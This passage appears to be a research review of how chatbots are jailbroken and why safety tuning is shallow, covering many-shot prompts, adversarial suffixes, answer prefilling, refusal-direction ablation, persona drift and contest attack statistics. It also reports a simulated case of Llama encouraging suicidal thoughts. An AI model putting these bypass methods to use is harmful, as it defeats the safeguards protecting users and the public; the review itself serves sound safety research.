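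Very rare behaviour was therefore easy to bring out. But the researchers looked at disagreeable and anti-immigration statements, which the model could produce in any sentence, so the experiment doesn't show how many sentences it would take to get accurate instructions for something dangerous. The theorem covers only the next sentence the model writes, though Wolf and colleagues say it could be restated for paragraphs, with different values of α and β.

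The proof doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the prompt, but finding it looks easier than the proof alone would suggest. The proof builds the prompt by sampling text from the bad part, which users can't access. Wolf and colleagues say their disagreeable copy was a good enough stand-in, and they prove under a further assumption that most texts from the bad part will work if they are long enough. An attacker can get a similar stand-in by downloading an open-weight model that someone has retrained to comply with everything.

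The remaining obstacle is prompt length. Wolf and colleagues note that a limit could in theory act as a safeguard, because it takes a longer prompt to undo a better-aligned model's training. Developers have instead been raising their limits, because users want to give chatbots whole books and codebases.

### Hundreds of examples in one prompt

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic described prompts that contain a long, invented dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another. The question the user wants answered comes last. The researchers generated the examples with a model trained to be helpful but not harmless, and tested the method on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B.

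Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0 in tests that included requests for violent and deceitful material, but 256 worked consistently. The success rate on the harmful requests was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. About 128 examples were enough to make all five models give the undesirable answers to questions that test for traits such as psychopathy.

The examples didn't have to match the subject of the final question. When that question was a request for help with deception, examples drawn only from discrimination failed, but a mixture from every category except deception worked as well as examples of deception. An attacker can therefore use this method to get help with a subject they know nothing about.

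To see how the effect grew, Anil and colleagues measured the probability that a model would give a particular harmful answer after n examples. They found a power law:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer})\big] = C\,n^{-s} + K$$

The left side is large when the harmful answer is unlikely. C sets the starting point, s is the slope on a graph with logarithmic scales, and K is the level the curve approaches as the number of examples grows.

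Suppose, for illustration, that C is 10, s is 0.5 and K is zero. If we treat the average as if it described one answer, the probability is about one in 22,000 after one example, 8 per cent after 16 and 54 per cent after 256. If safety tuning doubles C, the attacker needs 1,024 examples to reach 54 per cent, up from 256. If it halves s instead, the attacker needs more than 65,000. A developer would therefore much rather change s, the slope, than C.

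In the experiments, both ordinary safety training and training on the attack itself made harmful answers less likely at first, but adding examples to the prompt still raised their probability about as quickly as before. The training prompts contained up to ten examples and the tests up to 30, so the model hadn't learned to ignore the pattern in general. Combining the attack with a demand that the answer begin eagerly also reduced the number of examples needed, which undid some of the benefit of training.

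These models were from 2023, but *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same kind of power law in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a later Meta model. Many-shot attacks in their original form also require a programming interface, because ordinary chat windows don't let users insert invented assistant replies.

Defences other than tuning are also possible. Putting written warnings before and after a prompt with 205 examples cut the success rate on deception requests from 61 to 2 per cent, while adding examples of refusals cut it only to 54. The researchers hadn't checked whether the warnings made the model less useful, but the result shows that a long attack can fail. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes adding one fixed example of safe behaviour instead. The paper treats the attack as a drift similar to the effect of fine-tuning, much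 as Millière compared prompts to further training.

Many-shot attacks fit the mixture theorem in that a longer run of bad text brings out behaviour that tuning had made rare, but they don't follow the theorem's formula. If each sentence carried the same weight, the logarithm of the behaviour's probability would rise steadily and then level off. Instead, the attacks follow a power law, in which each new example matters less than the one before. Wolf and colleagues allow for a β that shrinks as the prompt grows, which would change the required length, so 14 or 21 sentences should not be read as a forecast for a real chatbot.

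It is also unclear whether these attacks need a hidden character. Anil and colleagues found similar power laws when models learned harmless tasks from examples, and Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a summary for general readers, calls the attack a special case of in-context learning. *Polynomial Regression as a Task for Understanding In-context Learning* (2024) describes a small model trained to predict points on a curve but never to go above a set limit. The model became more likely to break the limit as the prompt included more examples that broke it. Since this model only predicts numbers and has no character to play, learning from examples can undo a trained rule without any change of persona.

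### The Waluigi effect

Nardo's essay is named after Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's games. According to *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, another LessWrong post, the essay's central conjecture is that after training a model to have a desirable property, it becomes easier to get the exact opposite. If so, training a chatbot to be polite would make it easier to turn into a rude one.

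Part of the argument is that rules often appear near examples of people breaking them. If an online forum bans discussion of pink elephants, a reader can guess that someone has been discussing them. Similarly, a fictional character who must obey a long list of strict rules will probably rebel before the end of the book, and a system prompt full of prohibitions may read like the opening of such a story.

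Nardo also argues that specifying a polite, honest and knowledgeable assistant takes a lot of information, but specifying its opposite takes very little more, because a prompt only has to reverse the traits that training has already picked out.

The essay adds that such a switch tends to be permanent. A rude character may sometimes pretend to be polite, so polite replies can never fully rule it out. A polite character is never rude, so a single rude reply rules it out. Nardo saw support for this in transcripts where Bing Chat turned hostile and stayed hostile. *Waluigi Effect*, LessWrong's summary page on the subject, counts most jailbreaks, including DAN, as examples.

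A commenter on the essay answered the claim about permanence with a calculation. It assumes that Luigi always writes A, Waluigi writes A or B with equal probability, and the speaker is equally likely to be either at the start. Each A doubles the odds in favour of Luigi, so after ten of them the odds are 1,024 to one. The chance of ever seeing a B never exceeds 50 per cent, however long the conversation lasts, because half the time the speaker is Luigi.

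Another commenter pointed out that a model can process only a limited amount of text. If it uses only the last ten letters, the probability of Waluigi never drops below one in 1,025, and a B will eventually appear. If Waluigi then keeps writing B, the model never returns to Luigi. Nardo accepted that the collapse isn't inevitable and that a model could also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating the same word forever.

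The evidence is mostly against the stronger claim that safety tuning makes the opposite behaviour easier to bring out. Anil and colleagues found that many-shot attacks needed more examples after more safety training, when they should have needed fewer if the claim were true. Wolf and colleagues report that base models took little effort to provoke, so tuning hadn't made Llama worse than before. A commenter who got ChatGPT to give one harmful answer found that it went back to behaving well on the next request, though this was not a rigorous test.

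DAN is also a poor example of an opposite because, as another commenter noted, it is still friendly and informative, like ChatGPT with fewer restrictions. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* adds that the conjecture shouldn't hold for simple properties when both they and their opposites are already common in the training data, since a model can find either without tuning.

A weaker version is still plausible. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times as large in the tuned Llama model as in the base model, which suggests that tuning may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour. If tuning cut α from one in 1,000 to one in a billion while raising β from 1 to 5, the number of sentences needed for even odds would fall from about seven to four. Wolf and colleagues offer this only as an open conjecture, and their estimates come from stand-ins for the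 parts of one small model.

### The model's picture of the user

A chatbot's answer may also depend on the kind of person who seems to be asking. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) studied this in Llama 2 13B Chat in *Who's asking?*. They rewrote a standard set of harmful requests to make their purpose less obvious, and tested the model on 100 of them. It answered, or showed it was willing to answer, 39 per cent of the time.

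The researchers changed how the model represented the user in two ways. First, they put about 100 statements before the request, all describing the same kind of person, such as someone curious, altruistic, selfish or unlawful. Most of the antisocial descriptions made the model less likely to answer, but "curious" was the only favourable description that made it significantly more likely to answer.

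The second method, activation steering, changes the model's internal computation directly rather than through text. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations when the model answered yes and no to questions about a trait, such as selfishness, and averaged the differences. They could then add or subtract this average at one layer while the model read a harmful request.

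Steering had a larger effect than the written descriptions. Subtracting selfishness at layer 13 of 40 raised the response rate from 39 to 52 per cent, an increase of about a third. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried to steer the model directly away from refusing, the best result was only 7.7 per cent above the baseline. Written instructions to answer had almost no effect.

Using a tool that has a model describe its own activations in words, researchers found that some representations of the user led the model to interpret dangerous requests more charitably. This helps explain why claiming a job or purpose can persuade a model. The claim may make the request seem innocent, so the model doesn't refuse it.

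The favourable descriptions had little effect, which suggests that the model doesn't simply accept what users write about themselves. The researchers suspect that it treats people who announce their own virtues as untrustworthy. However, most of the written descriptions, good or bad, also made the model refuse harmless requests, so it may have been reacting to a strange prompt. And chat users can't steer the model's activations. The study shows that a model's impression of the user can affect refusals, but it doesn't show that an attacker can easily control that impression.

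The success rates are also fairly rough. The researchers counted how often a model was willing to answer, not whether the answer was harmful, and the people who checked a sample agreed only moderately with one another.

The same study gives some evidence that safety tuning leaves harmful material in the model. When the researchers skipped the later layers and turned the activations of earlier ones directly into text, they often got a harmful answer to a request that the full model refused.

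### The Assistant Axis

If safety tuning gives a model one default character among many, that character should be detectable in the model's activations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for it in three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant and teacher to ghost and pirate, and answer 240 questions under several system prompts. They then averaged the activations for each role into one list of numbers.

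The researchers then looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professionals, such as reviewers and consultants. The default assistant was very close to the professional end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the assistant's average activations and those of all the other roles.

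Much of this structure seems to exist before safety tuning. The main directions were nearly identical in the base and tuned versions of Gemma. Lu and colleagues also pushed the activations of two base models towards the assistant end and had them complete a sentence about their job. The models then wrote more often as therapists and consultants and less often about a religious purpose. This is fairly direct evidence that tuning selects and adjusts a character the model has already learned from human writing.

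The axis also affects jailbreaks. From an existing collection, the researchers took 1,100 prompts that give the model a persona likely to comply with a harmful request. These prompts succeeded 65 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent when the same questions were asked without a persona. Pushing the model's activations towards the assistant end of the axis made harmful answers much less common. In most cases the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

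Moving away from the assistant character isn't harmful in itself. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers after playing the demon. Across all the roles, distance from the assistant correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with harmful answers to a later question. Leaving the default character seems to make bad behaviour possible, and the new character determines much of how the model then behaves.

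### Drift without a jailbreak

A model can also leave its default character when nobody has asked it to play a role. Lu and colleagues call this persona drift. They had three other chatbots act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns about coding, writing, emotional problems or the nature of AI. The models stayed close to their default assistant character when they helped with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI.

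The messages that moved the models furthest included personal confessions, requests for a particular literary voice and demands that the model reflect on its own nature. Kevin Roose asked Bing Chat about its nature before it declared its love for him. Nobody outside Microsoft can measure the activations from that conversation, but the drift in these experiments shows how such a conversation could go wrong even when the user hides no instruction and isn't trying to get around a refusal.

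In one simulated conversation, a distressed user grew attached to Llama and withdrew from other people. Llama was cautious at first, but it later claimed a special relationship with the user and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. OpenAI has described ChatGPT's safeguards weakening in a similar way during long conversations, although one simulated case can't show how often this happens.

But drift doesn't seem to build up by itself. The user's latest message predicted more than half of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about a tenth of the variation in how far it moved from its previous reply. A long conversation may matter mainly because it leads users to write messages they wouldn't have started with.

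Models can also return to the assistant persona after playing another character. In one test, Qwen played a dealer in inside information and gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to the assistant's range, and it then refused to help with a fake passport in half the runs. This is hard to reconcile with Nardo's claim that a model rarely recovers from a bad persona, since the prompt that created the dealer was still in the conversation.

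To limit drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum for how assistant-like the activations could be:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the direction of the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ measures how far h lies along that direction, and τ is the minimum allowed value. If τ is 5 and ⟨h, v⟩ is 7, the formula leaves the activations unchanged. If ⟨h, v⟩ is 3, it adds 2 in the direction of the assistant. Because the formula acts only when ⟨h, v⟩ is below the minimum, most ordinary answers should change little.

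The researchers applied this to eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. It cut harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering the models' scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In the conversation with the distressed user, Llama recognised the signs of danger and suggested contact with other people. But the simulated user's messages were fixed in advance, so the test couldn't show how a person would respond to the better replies.

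If the original success rate was between 65 and 89 per cent, a 60 per cent cut would still leave it at around 26 to 35 per cent. The researchers also chose the settings partly by how well they worked on these jailbreaks, so the cut may be smaller on others. The prompts were collected before the method existed, and an attacker who knew about the method might find a persona that does harm while staying close to the assistant. An attacker can also disguise the harm in a request, for example by encoding it in Base64, without changing the persona.

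Lu and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models or models that reason before they answer. They also assume that a single direction captures the assistant's character, which they think is probably an oversimplification.

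## What fine-tuning changes inside the model

Safety tuning could prevent harmful answers by removing a model's ability to write them, or only by making the model less likely to use that ability. Successful jailbreaks suggest that much of the ability remains, but they show only what a chatbot writes. Researchers who have a model's parameters can also compare its predictions with those of its base model, or change its activations and observe the effect. Their results mostly support the view that tuning leaves the ability in place, and help explain why a few compliant words can undo so much training.

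### Shallow alignment

A bookshop's chatbot might be tuned to talk only about books. If a customer asks it to recommend a film, a reply that begins with "Sorry" will naturally go on to say that it can only help with books, while one that begins with "A good choice would be" will naturally go on to name a film. Tuning can produce the first reply nearly every time just by making "Sorry" the most likely first word. The model still contains the same information about films, and it will probably name one if something makes it start the other way.

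*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety tuning mostly changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens of an answer, and calls this shallow alignment. In tests on 330 harmful instructions, the tuned Llama 2 7B Chat began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 per cent of the time, and Google's tuned Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" 96.7 per cent of the time.

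The researchers then made the base versions of both models begin their answers with phrases like these. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the instructions with no set opening, but to only 2.1 per cent when the answer began "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma the rate fell from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent. Neither base model had safety training, but both had learned from ordinary text that people who say they can't do something rarely go on to do it. The opening has to make the refusal fairly clear, since "I apologize" on its own lowered both rates only to about 14 per cent.

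To find where tuning had made a difference, Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 write harmful answers to the same instructions. They showed each tuned model and its base model the beginning of an answer, compared their predictions for the next token, and repeated this at every position. The measure was the same divergence that preference training penalises:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{tuned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

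Here x is the instruction and $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before token k. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much larger over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later on, when the tuned model predicted the next token much as its base model did.

The researchers then tested whether the tuned model would finish a harmful answer. The previous comparison doesn't prove that it would, because two models can make the same next-word prediction for innocent reasons. With no opening supplied, Llama 2 7B Chat almost never answered harmfully. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1 per cent of the time. The rate was 51.5 per cent with ten tokens and only 57.0 per cent with 40, so most of the loss of protection came within the first few words.

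Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can write the start of its answer, and in 2024 Anthropic's programming interface for Claude also allowed this. Someone using an ordinary chat window can only ask the model to start with particular words, as in prefix injection, and the model may refuse.

### Why training stops at the opening

The probability that a model gives a particular harmful answer h to an instruction x is a product:

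$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

The first factor is the probability of the answer's first token, and the second is the probability of the rest given that token. Suppose a compliant opening is a single token, and a base model produces it half the time and then completes the harmful answer 90 per cent of the time. The model gives the harmful answer 45 per cent of the time overall. If tuning cuts the first factor to one in 1,000 without changing the second, the total falls to 0.09 per cent. A tester who sends plain requests will find the model very safe, even though an attacker who can get it to start with the compliant opening will still succeed 90 per cent of the time.

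Qi and colleagues argue that ordinary training does little to change the second factor. People who write example answers don't naturally write one that starts helping with a burglary and then refuses mid-sentence. Preference training scores answers the model writes itself. If only one in 1,000 opens compliantly, the other 999 don't teach the model what to do after such an opening. The penalty for moving away from the starting model also has hardly any effect there, because it is averaged over the model's own answers.

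Shallow alignment also helps explain why repeating a prompt can work, since each attempt is another chance that the reply won't begin with a refusal. An attack on Llama 2 7B Chat that varied only how randomly the model picked its words succeeded on 54.9 per cent of the 330 instructions.

Further training can undo refusals quickly for a similar reason. Qi and colleagues trained the same model on 100 harmful questions and answers. After six updates to its parameters, its rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent, and its predictions had changed most for the first few tokens. In another experiment with this kind of training, a strong penalty for changing the model's predictions for the first five tokens kept the rate to 4.6 per cent, compared with 88.9 per cent without the penalty.

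That is good evidence that much of the protection depends on the opening. The penalty doesn't protect a model that an attacker has downloaded, since the attacker can leave it out, but it could help a company that trains its own models on data from customers.

### Strings found by automated search

If the opening matters this much, an attacker can search for text that makes a compliant opening more likely. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated this search in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program looked for a string of tokens to add to a harmful request, scoring each candidate by how likely it made the model to begin its answer by agreeing and restating the request. Without the restatement, a string could succeed by changing the subject. The search doesn't favour strings that make sense to people, so the results tend to look like gibberish.

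The program needed access to a model's parameters, so the researchers ran it on small open models. They searched for a single string that worked on 25 requests, then tried it on 100 others. It worked on 98 per cent of these with Vicuna 7B, a model trained on ChatGPT's answers. A string found the same way worked on 84 per cent with Llama 2 7B Chat.

The strings also worked on models whose parameters the researchers couldn't see, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. The table shows the percentage of 388 new requests for which the attack succeeded. In the last column, an attack counts as a success if any of four strings worked.

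| Model | Plain request | Request plus demand for an eager opening | Any of four searched strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2 | 6 | 87 |
| GPT-4 | 8 | 13 | 47 |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Claude 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| PaLM 2, the model behind Bard | 0 | 0 | 66 |

The rates for a single string were lower, reaching at most 47 per cent on GPT-3.5 and 35 per cent on GPT-4 for the short strings. PaLM 2 was also allowed eight attempts at each request, so its rate isn't directly comparable with the others.

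Zou and colleagues suggest that the strings transferred well to OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's responses. That can't fully explain it, since the strings also transferred to PaLM 2 and the first Claude. The researchers shared their preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing.

These rates are out of date, because the companies have replaced all five models. Even in 2023, Claude 2 resisted the strings almost completely. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, still lists searches guided by a model's probabilities among the three most common kinds of published jailbreak. It adds that these searches take a lot of computation, and that most published attacks now need only the model's ordinary input and output.

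### A direction for refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for refusal in the activations of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Like Ghandeharioun and colleagues in their steering experiments, they took the difference between two average activations, here for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They did this at every layer and at each formatting token between the user's message and the model's reply, then kept the one difference that controlled refusals best while otherwise changing the model least.

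To remove this direction, the researchers subtracted from each activation x the part that lies along it, where $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length one:

$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

If activations had only two numbers and the direction were the first, removing it would turn (3, 4) into (0, 4). Real activations have thousands of numbers, so removing the direction leaves nearly everything else unchanged. With it removed, the models refused much less often and gave unsafe answers much more often on 100 harmful requests that they had almost always refused before. Adding the direction had the opposite effect. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined, saying yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

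This is some of the strongest evidence that tuning leaves harmful abilities in place. The method uses harmful questions but no harmful answers, so it can't have taught the models anything dangerous. It also left their other abilities mostly intact. Llama 3 70B's score on a broad knowledge test, for example, went from 79.9 to 79.8 per cent. Scores fell more consistently on TruthfulQA, a test whose questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes come close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

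Some models still refused some harmful requests after Arditi and colleagues removed the direction. They made the change permanent by editing the parameters, then tested the models on 159 harmful requests. The edited Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9 per cent of them without its usual system prompt, but only 22.6 per cent with it. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B.

Searched strings may work by reducing activity along the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues found one string that worked on Qwen 1.8B. Adding it to harmful requests reduced activity along the direction to about the level of harmless requests, while a random string of the same length had no such effect. The parts of the model that contribute most to the direction normally draw on the user's instruction, but with the searched string they drew on the string instead. The researchers tested only one string on one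 small model, and they note that it is unclear how well attacks developed on open models transfer to closed ones.

Later work connects the refusal direction with shallow alignment. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) translated this direction in three small models directly into vocabulary, and the most prominent words included typical refusal openings such as "As" and "Regret". Changing the activations along the direction made the Qwen3 and Gemma models begin their responses with a refusal word every time. The direction and the stock opening therefore seem to be parts of one mechanism, at least in small models.

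If so, a format that leaves no room for an apology should also suppress refusals. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports this effect for multiple-choice questions that the model must answer with a single letter.

### More than one direction

Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that describing refusal as a single direction is too simple. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of comparing averages. They found several directions that controlled refusal in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, as well as cones of such directions. Each cone contains every mixture of a few basic directions with no negative weights, and every mixture affects refusal.

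Some of these directions were also independent, in that intervening on one left the others unaffected. This suggests that refusal relies on several mechanisms. Arditi and colleagues' method could easily miss this, because subtracting one average from another always gives only one direction at each position.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 sets of prompts to find out whether models refuse different things in different ways. The sets included requests for help with crime, requests that a chatbot has no means to carry out, and questions too incomplete to answer. Each set gave its own direction. Two directions typically had a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles, so they were often about 60 degrees apart.

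Adding any of these directions nevertheless had much the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, and the choice of direction mainly affected whether it cited a policy, asked for missing information or politely changed the subject. The directions differed more when they were removed. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests that were incomplete or impossible, or that treated the chatbot as a person.

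*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly reports that refusing because a request is harmful and refusing because the model doesn't know the answer share a dominant direction, but that each also has its own features.

These findings bear more on how refusals work than on whether the model keeps its harmful abilities. Researchers can still get the refused answers by changing the model's activations, whether they remove one direction or choose among several. But a developer who protected only the original direction might leave other ways to switch refusals off.

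### Recognising harm without refusing it

Whether a request is harmful often depends on a combination of words. Designing a bicycle is harmless and so is studying the history of bombs, but designing a bomb is not. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, built an artificial language with this property, in which neither the task nor its object settles the matter alone. They trained a small model on it, then tuned the model to give an empty reply to unsafe combinations. Because they controlled all the data, they could see exactly what tuning had changed:

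$$W_{\text{tuned}} = W_{\text{before}} + \Delta W$$

Fine-tuning made a small change, ΔW, to the parameters W of one part of a layer. This change had a large effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones. It moved unsafe inputs in directions that the earlier parameters hardly used, so safe and unsafe inputs ended up in separate clusters. The pattern held for three tuning methods, including unlearning, which is intended to make a model forget. Llama 2 and Llama 3 also separated safe inputs from unsafe ones after tuning.

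The researchers then attacked the small model with artificial versions of competing objectives and mismatched generalization. These jailbreaks succeeded between 31.5 and 97.2 per cent of the time against one form of preference training. When they succeeded, the activations looked like those of safe inputs, and ΔW had little effect on them. The resemblance was closer for stronger attacks. On this account, tuning adds extra processing that only some inputs trigger, and a successful jailbreak avoids triggering it, so the model responds as it would have before tuning.

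When a model answers a harmful request despite its safety tuning, it may have failed to register the harm, or it may have registered the harm without refusing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found signs of the second in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At the last token of the user's message, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. At the last formatting token before the reply, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. When the researchers left out the formatting tokens after the message, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 96.0 to 58.9 per cent.

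A second experiment separated the two signals more directly. The researchers gave the models harmless requests, such as how to "kill" the lights in a room, and asked whether the request could cause harm. Adding the direction for harmfulness tended to change the models' normal answer of no to yes, while adding the direction for refusal left it at no. Arditi and colleagues had left open what their direction represented. This result suggests that the refusal direction controls whether a model declines a request, not whether it judges the request harmful.

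Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weakened the signal for refusal while the signal for harm remained. Training a model to accept harmful requests also left the signal for harm almost unchanged. These results qualify Jain and colleagues' finding that attacked inputs resembled safe ones inside the model, although that study used mostly artificial data and different measurements. Both accounts could be right about different attacks. The cases in which DeepSeek R1's output included a safety concern but still answered the request look more like a failure to act on detected harm than a failure to detect it.

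*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the signal for harm can even grow while a model is writing a harmful answer. The signal is hard to read from the words of the answer itself. But when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, the activations at that marker distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answer went on. The model therefore had the information it needed to stop, but its training had not made it stop.

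### Training for deeper refusal

One objection is that shallowness comes from particular training recipes and that a better recipe would correct it. Qi and colleagues largely agree. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat further training on 256 examples that paired a harmful request with a refusal. Half the time, the refusal came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. These examples are incoherent because the answer abruptly turns into a refusal, but they cover a situation that ordinary training leaves out, in which the model has already started a harmful answer. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on harmless requests paired with its own earlier answers. The table shows the percentage of requests in each test for which the attack succeeded.

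| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of the answer supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Searched strings, the 330 instructions | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Searched strings, requests from Zou and colleagues' collection | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied randomness settings, the 330 instructions | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The training made the model only slightly less useful. Its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5 per cent of the time, down from 51.8 per cent. Its predictions deep into a harmful answer also diverged much more from the base model's.

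The results partly support the objection. Supplying the opening of the answer nearly stopped working as an attack, but strings found by automated search still succeeded on almost a fifth of requests. Training the model on harmful examples could still break its refusals, though often less completely than before. The researchers ran these tests themselves on one small model from 2023. Every attack in the table works by getting past the opening of the answer, and deeper refusal should help most against attacks of that kind. A request written in verse or Base64 may not trigger a refusal at any depth.

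*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares direct preference optimization, a common form of preference training that needs no separate reward model, with a version that proceeds in stages. Across three models, the staged version suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly in total. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, average suppression was 3.3 on the paper's scale with the standard version and 9.0 with the staged one. Models trained in stages also resisted supplied openings better. The training method clearly matters, but a standard one still produced fairly shallow refusals two years after Qi and colleagues described the problem.

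Teaching a model to break off can also backfire, as it did for Qwen3 in the experiment with incomplete prompts. The unfinished text in that experiment was in the user's prompt, not the model's answer, so the result doesn't contradict Qi and colleagues. But it suggests that their method may not work in similar situations.

Broader comparisons don't settle how well deeper refusal works. Xu and colleagues tested 13 attacks against 5 defences, but they assumed that the attacker can't supply the start of an answer, the attack that deeper refusal resists best. They describe further training as one of the most common defences and a potentially durable one, though developers have to repeat it for every model.

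## How easy manipulation is today, and how this is measured

Someone with enough time, money or skill may still manipulate a chatbot that resists nearly every attempt. Testers therefore measure how often a single attempt succeeds, or how often at least one of many attempts does. They also estimate the money or expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a subject. How much a jailbroken model helps an attacker is a separate question, since incorrect instructions are of little use.

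### Averages and worst cases

A success rate is an average over particular attackers, wordings and requests. A company can use it to estimate how many harmful answers its chatbot will give in a month. It is less useful for judging whether a determined group could get help with a weapon, because that depends on the best attack the group can find.

Suppose a model refuses 999 out of 1,000 wordings of a request. Its average failure rate is 0.1 per cent, but whoever finds the remaining wording can use it again or post it online. For everyone who has that wording, the success rate may be close to 100 per cent.

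Testers can make an average more precise by sending more prompts, but they can't measure the worst case this way. A successful attack proves that a model is at least that weak, but testers who find no attack can't rule out that other people or methods would succeed.

### From one attempt to many

The security company Gray Swan runs contests in which people try to break AI models for prize money, without knowing which model they are attacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests from December 2026, includes the results of a contest held from 16 to 27 November, in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages. Of these, 2.8 per cent succeeded. The success rate per attempt was lowest against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3 per cent, and highest against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4 per cent.

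If every attempt had the same chance p of success, whatever came before it, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For GPT-6.1 Terra this gives 6 per cent after 20 attempts, 26 per cent after 100 and 78 per cent after 500, and for Nemotron 91 per cent after 20. On this assumption, someone who kept trying for a day or two would probably manage to manipulate even the model in the contest that was hardest to manipulate.

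Real attempts aren't independent, however. Gray Swan counts each user message as an attempt, so several attempts can belong to one conversation, where each message builds on the last. Attackers also learn from refusals, so their later attempts should be better than their first.

Attackers also differ in how often they succeed. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 contestants broke any model, and those who did averaged 133 breaks each. The average contestant sent more than 1,200 messages. If each message had had a 2.8 per cent chance of success, someone who sent that many would almost certainly have broken a model. But many of the unsuccessful contestants may have given up early, so the totals don't separate skill from persistence.

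Differences in attackers' skill can change the result a great deal. If one attacker in ten succeeds on 3 per cent of attempts and the other nine never succeed, the average is still 0.3 per cent per attempt. After 100 attempts, a skilled attacker has a 95 per cent chance of having succeeded at least once, while an attacker picked at random has about a 10 per cent chance. The formula's 26 per cent is therefore too high for most attackers and far too low for the skilled ones, who are the ones a developer should worry about.

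The number of attempts also matters when comparing published results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, on a test of prompt injection, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a 2.3 per cent chance of failing at least once in 15 attacks, and Nemotron a 94.3 per cent chance. If the attacks were independent, Argon's failure rate per attack would be less than 0.2 per cent, so its 2.3 per cent would not indicate a similar level of safety to the 2.8 per cent from the contest.

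Gray Swan tests models separately on chemical and biological weapons, using jailbreaks of one or several turns. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra failed on 1.4 per cent of single attempts in the chemical test and 2.9 per cent in the biological one. Google's Gemini 4 Neon failed on 5.7 and 6.2 per cent, respectively. iAfrica reports that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. Some of this is because each new attempt is another chance to succeed, even if the safeguards don't change.

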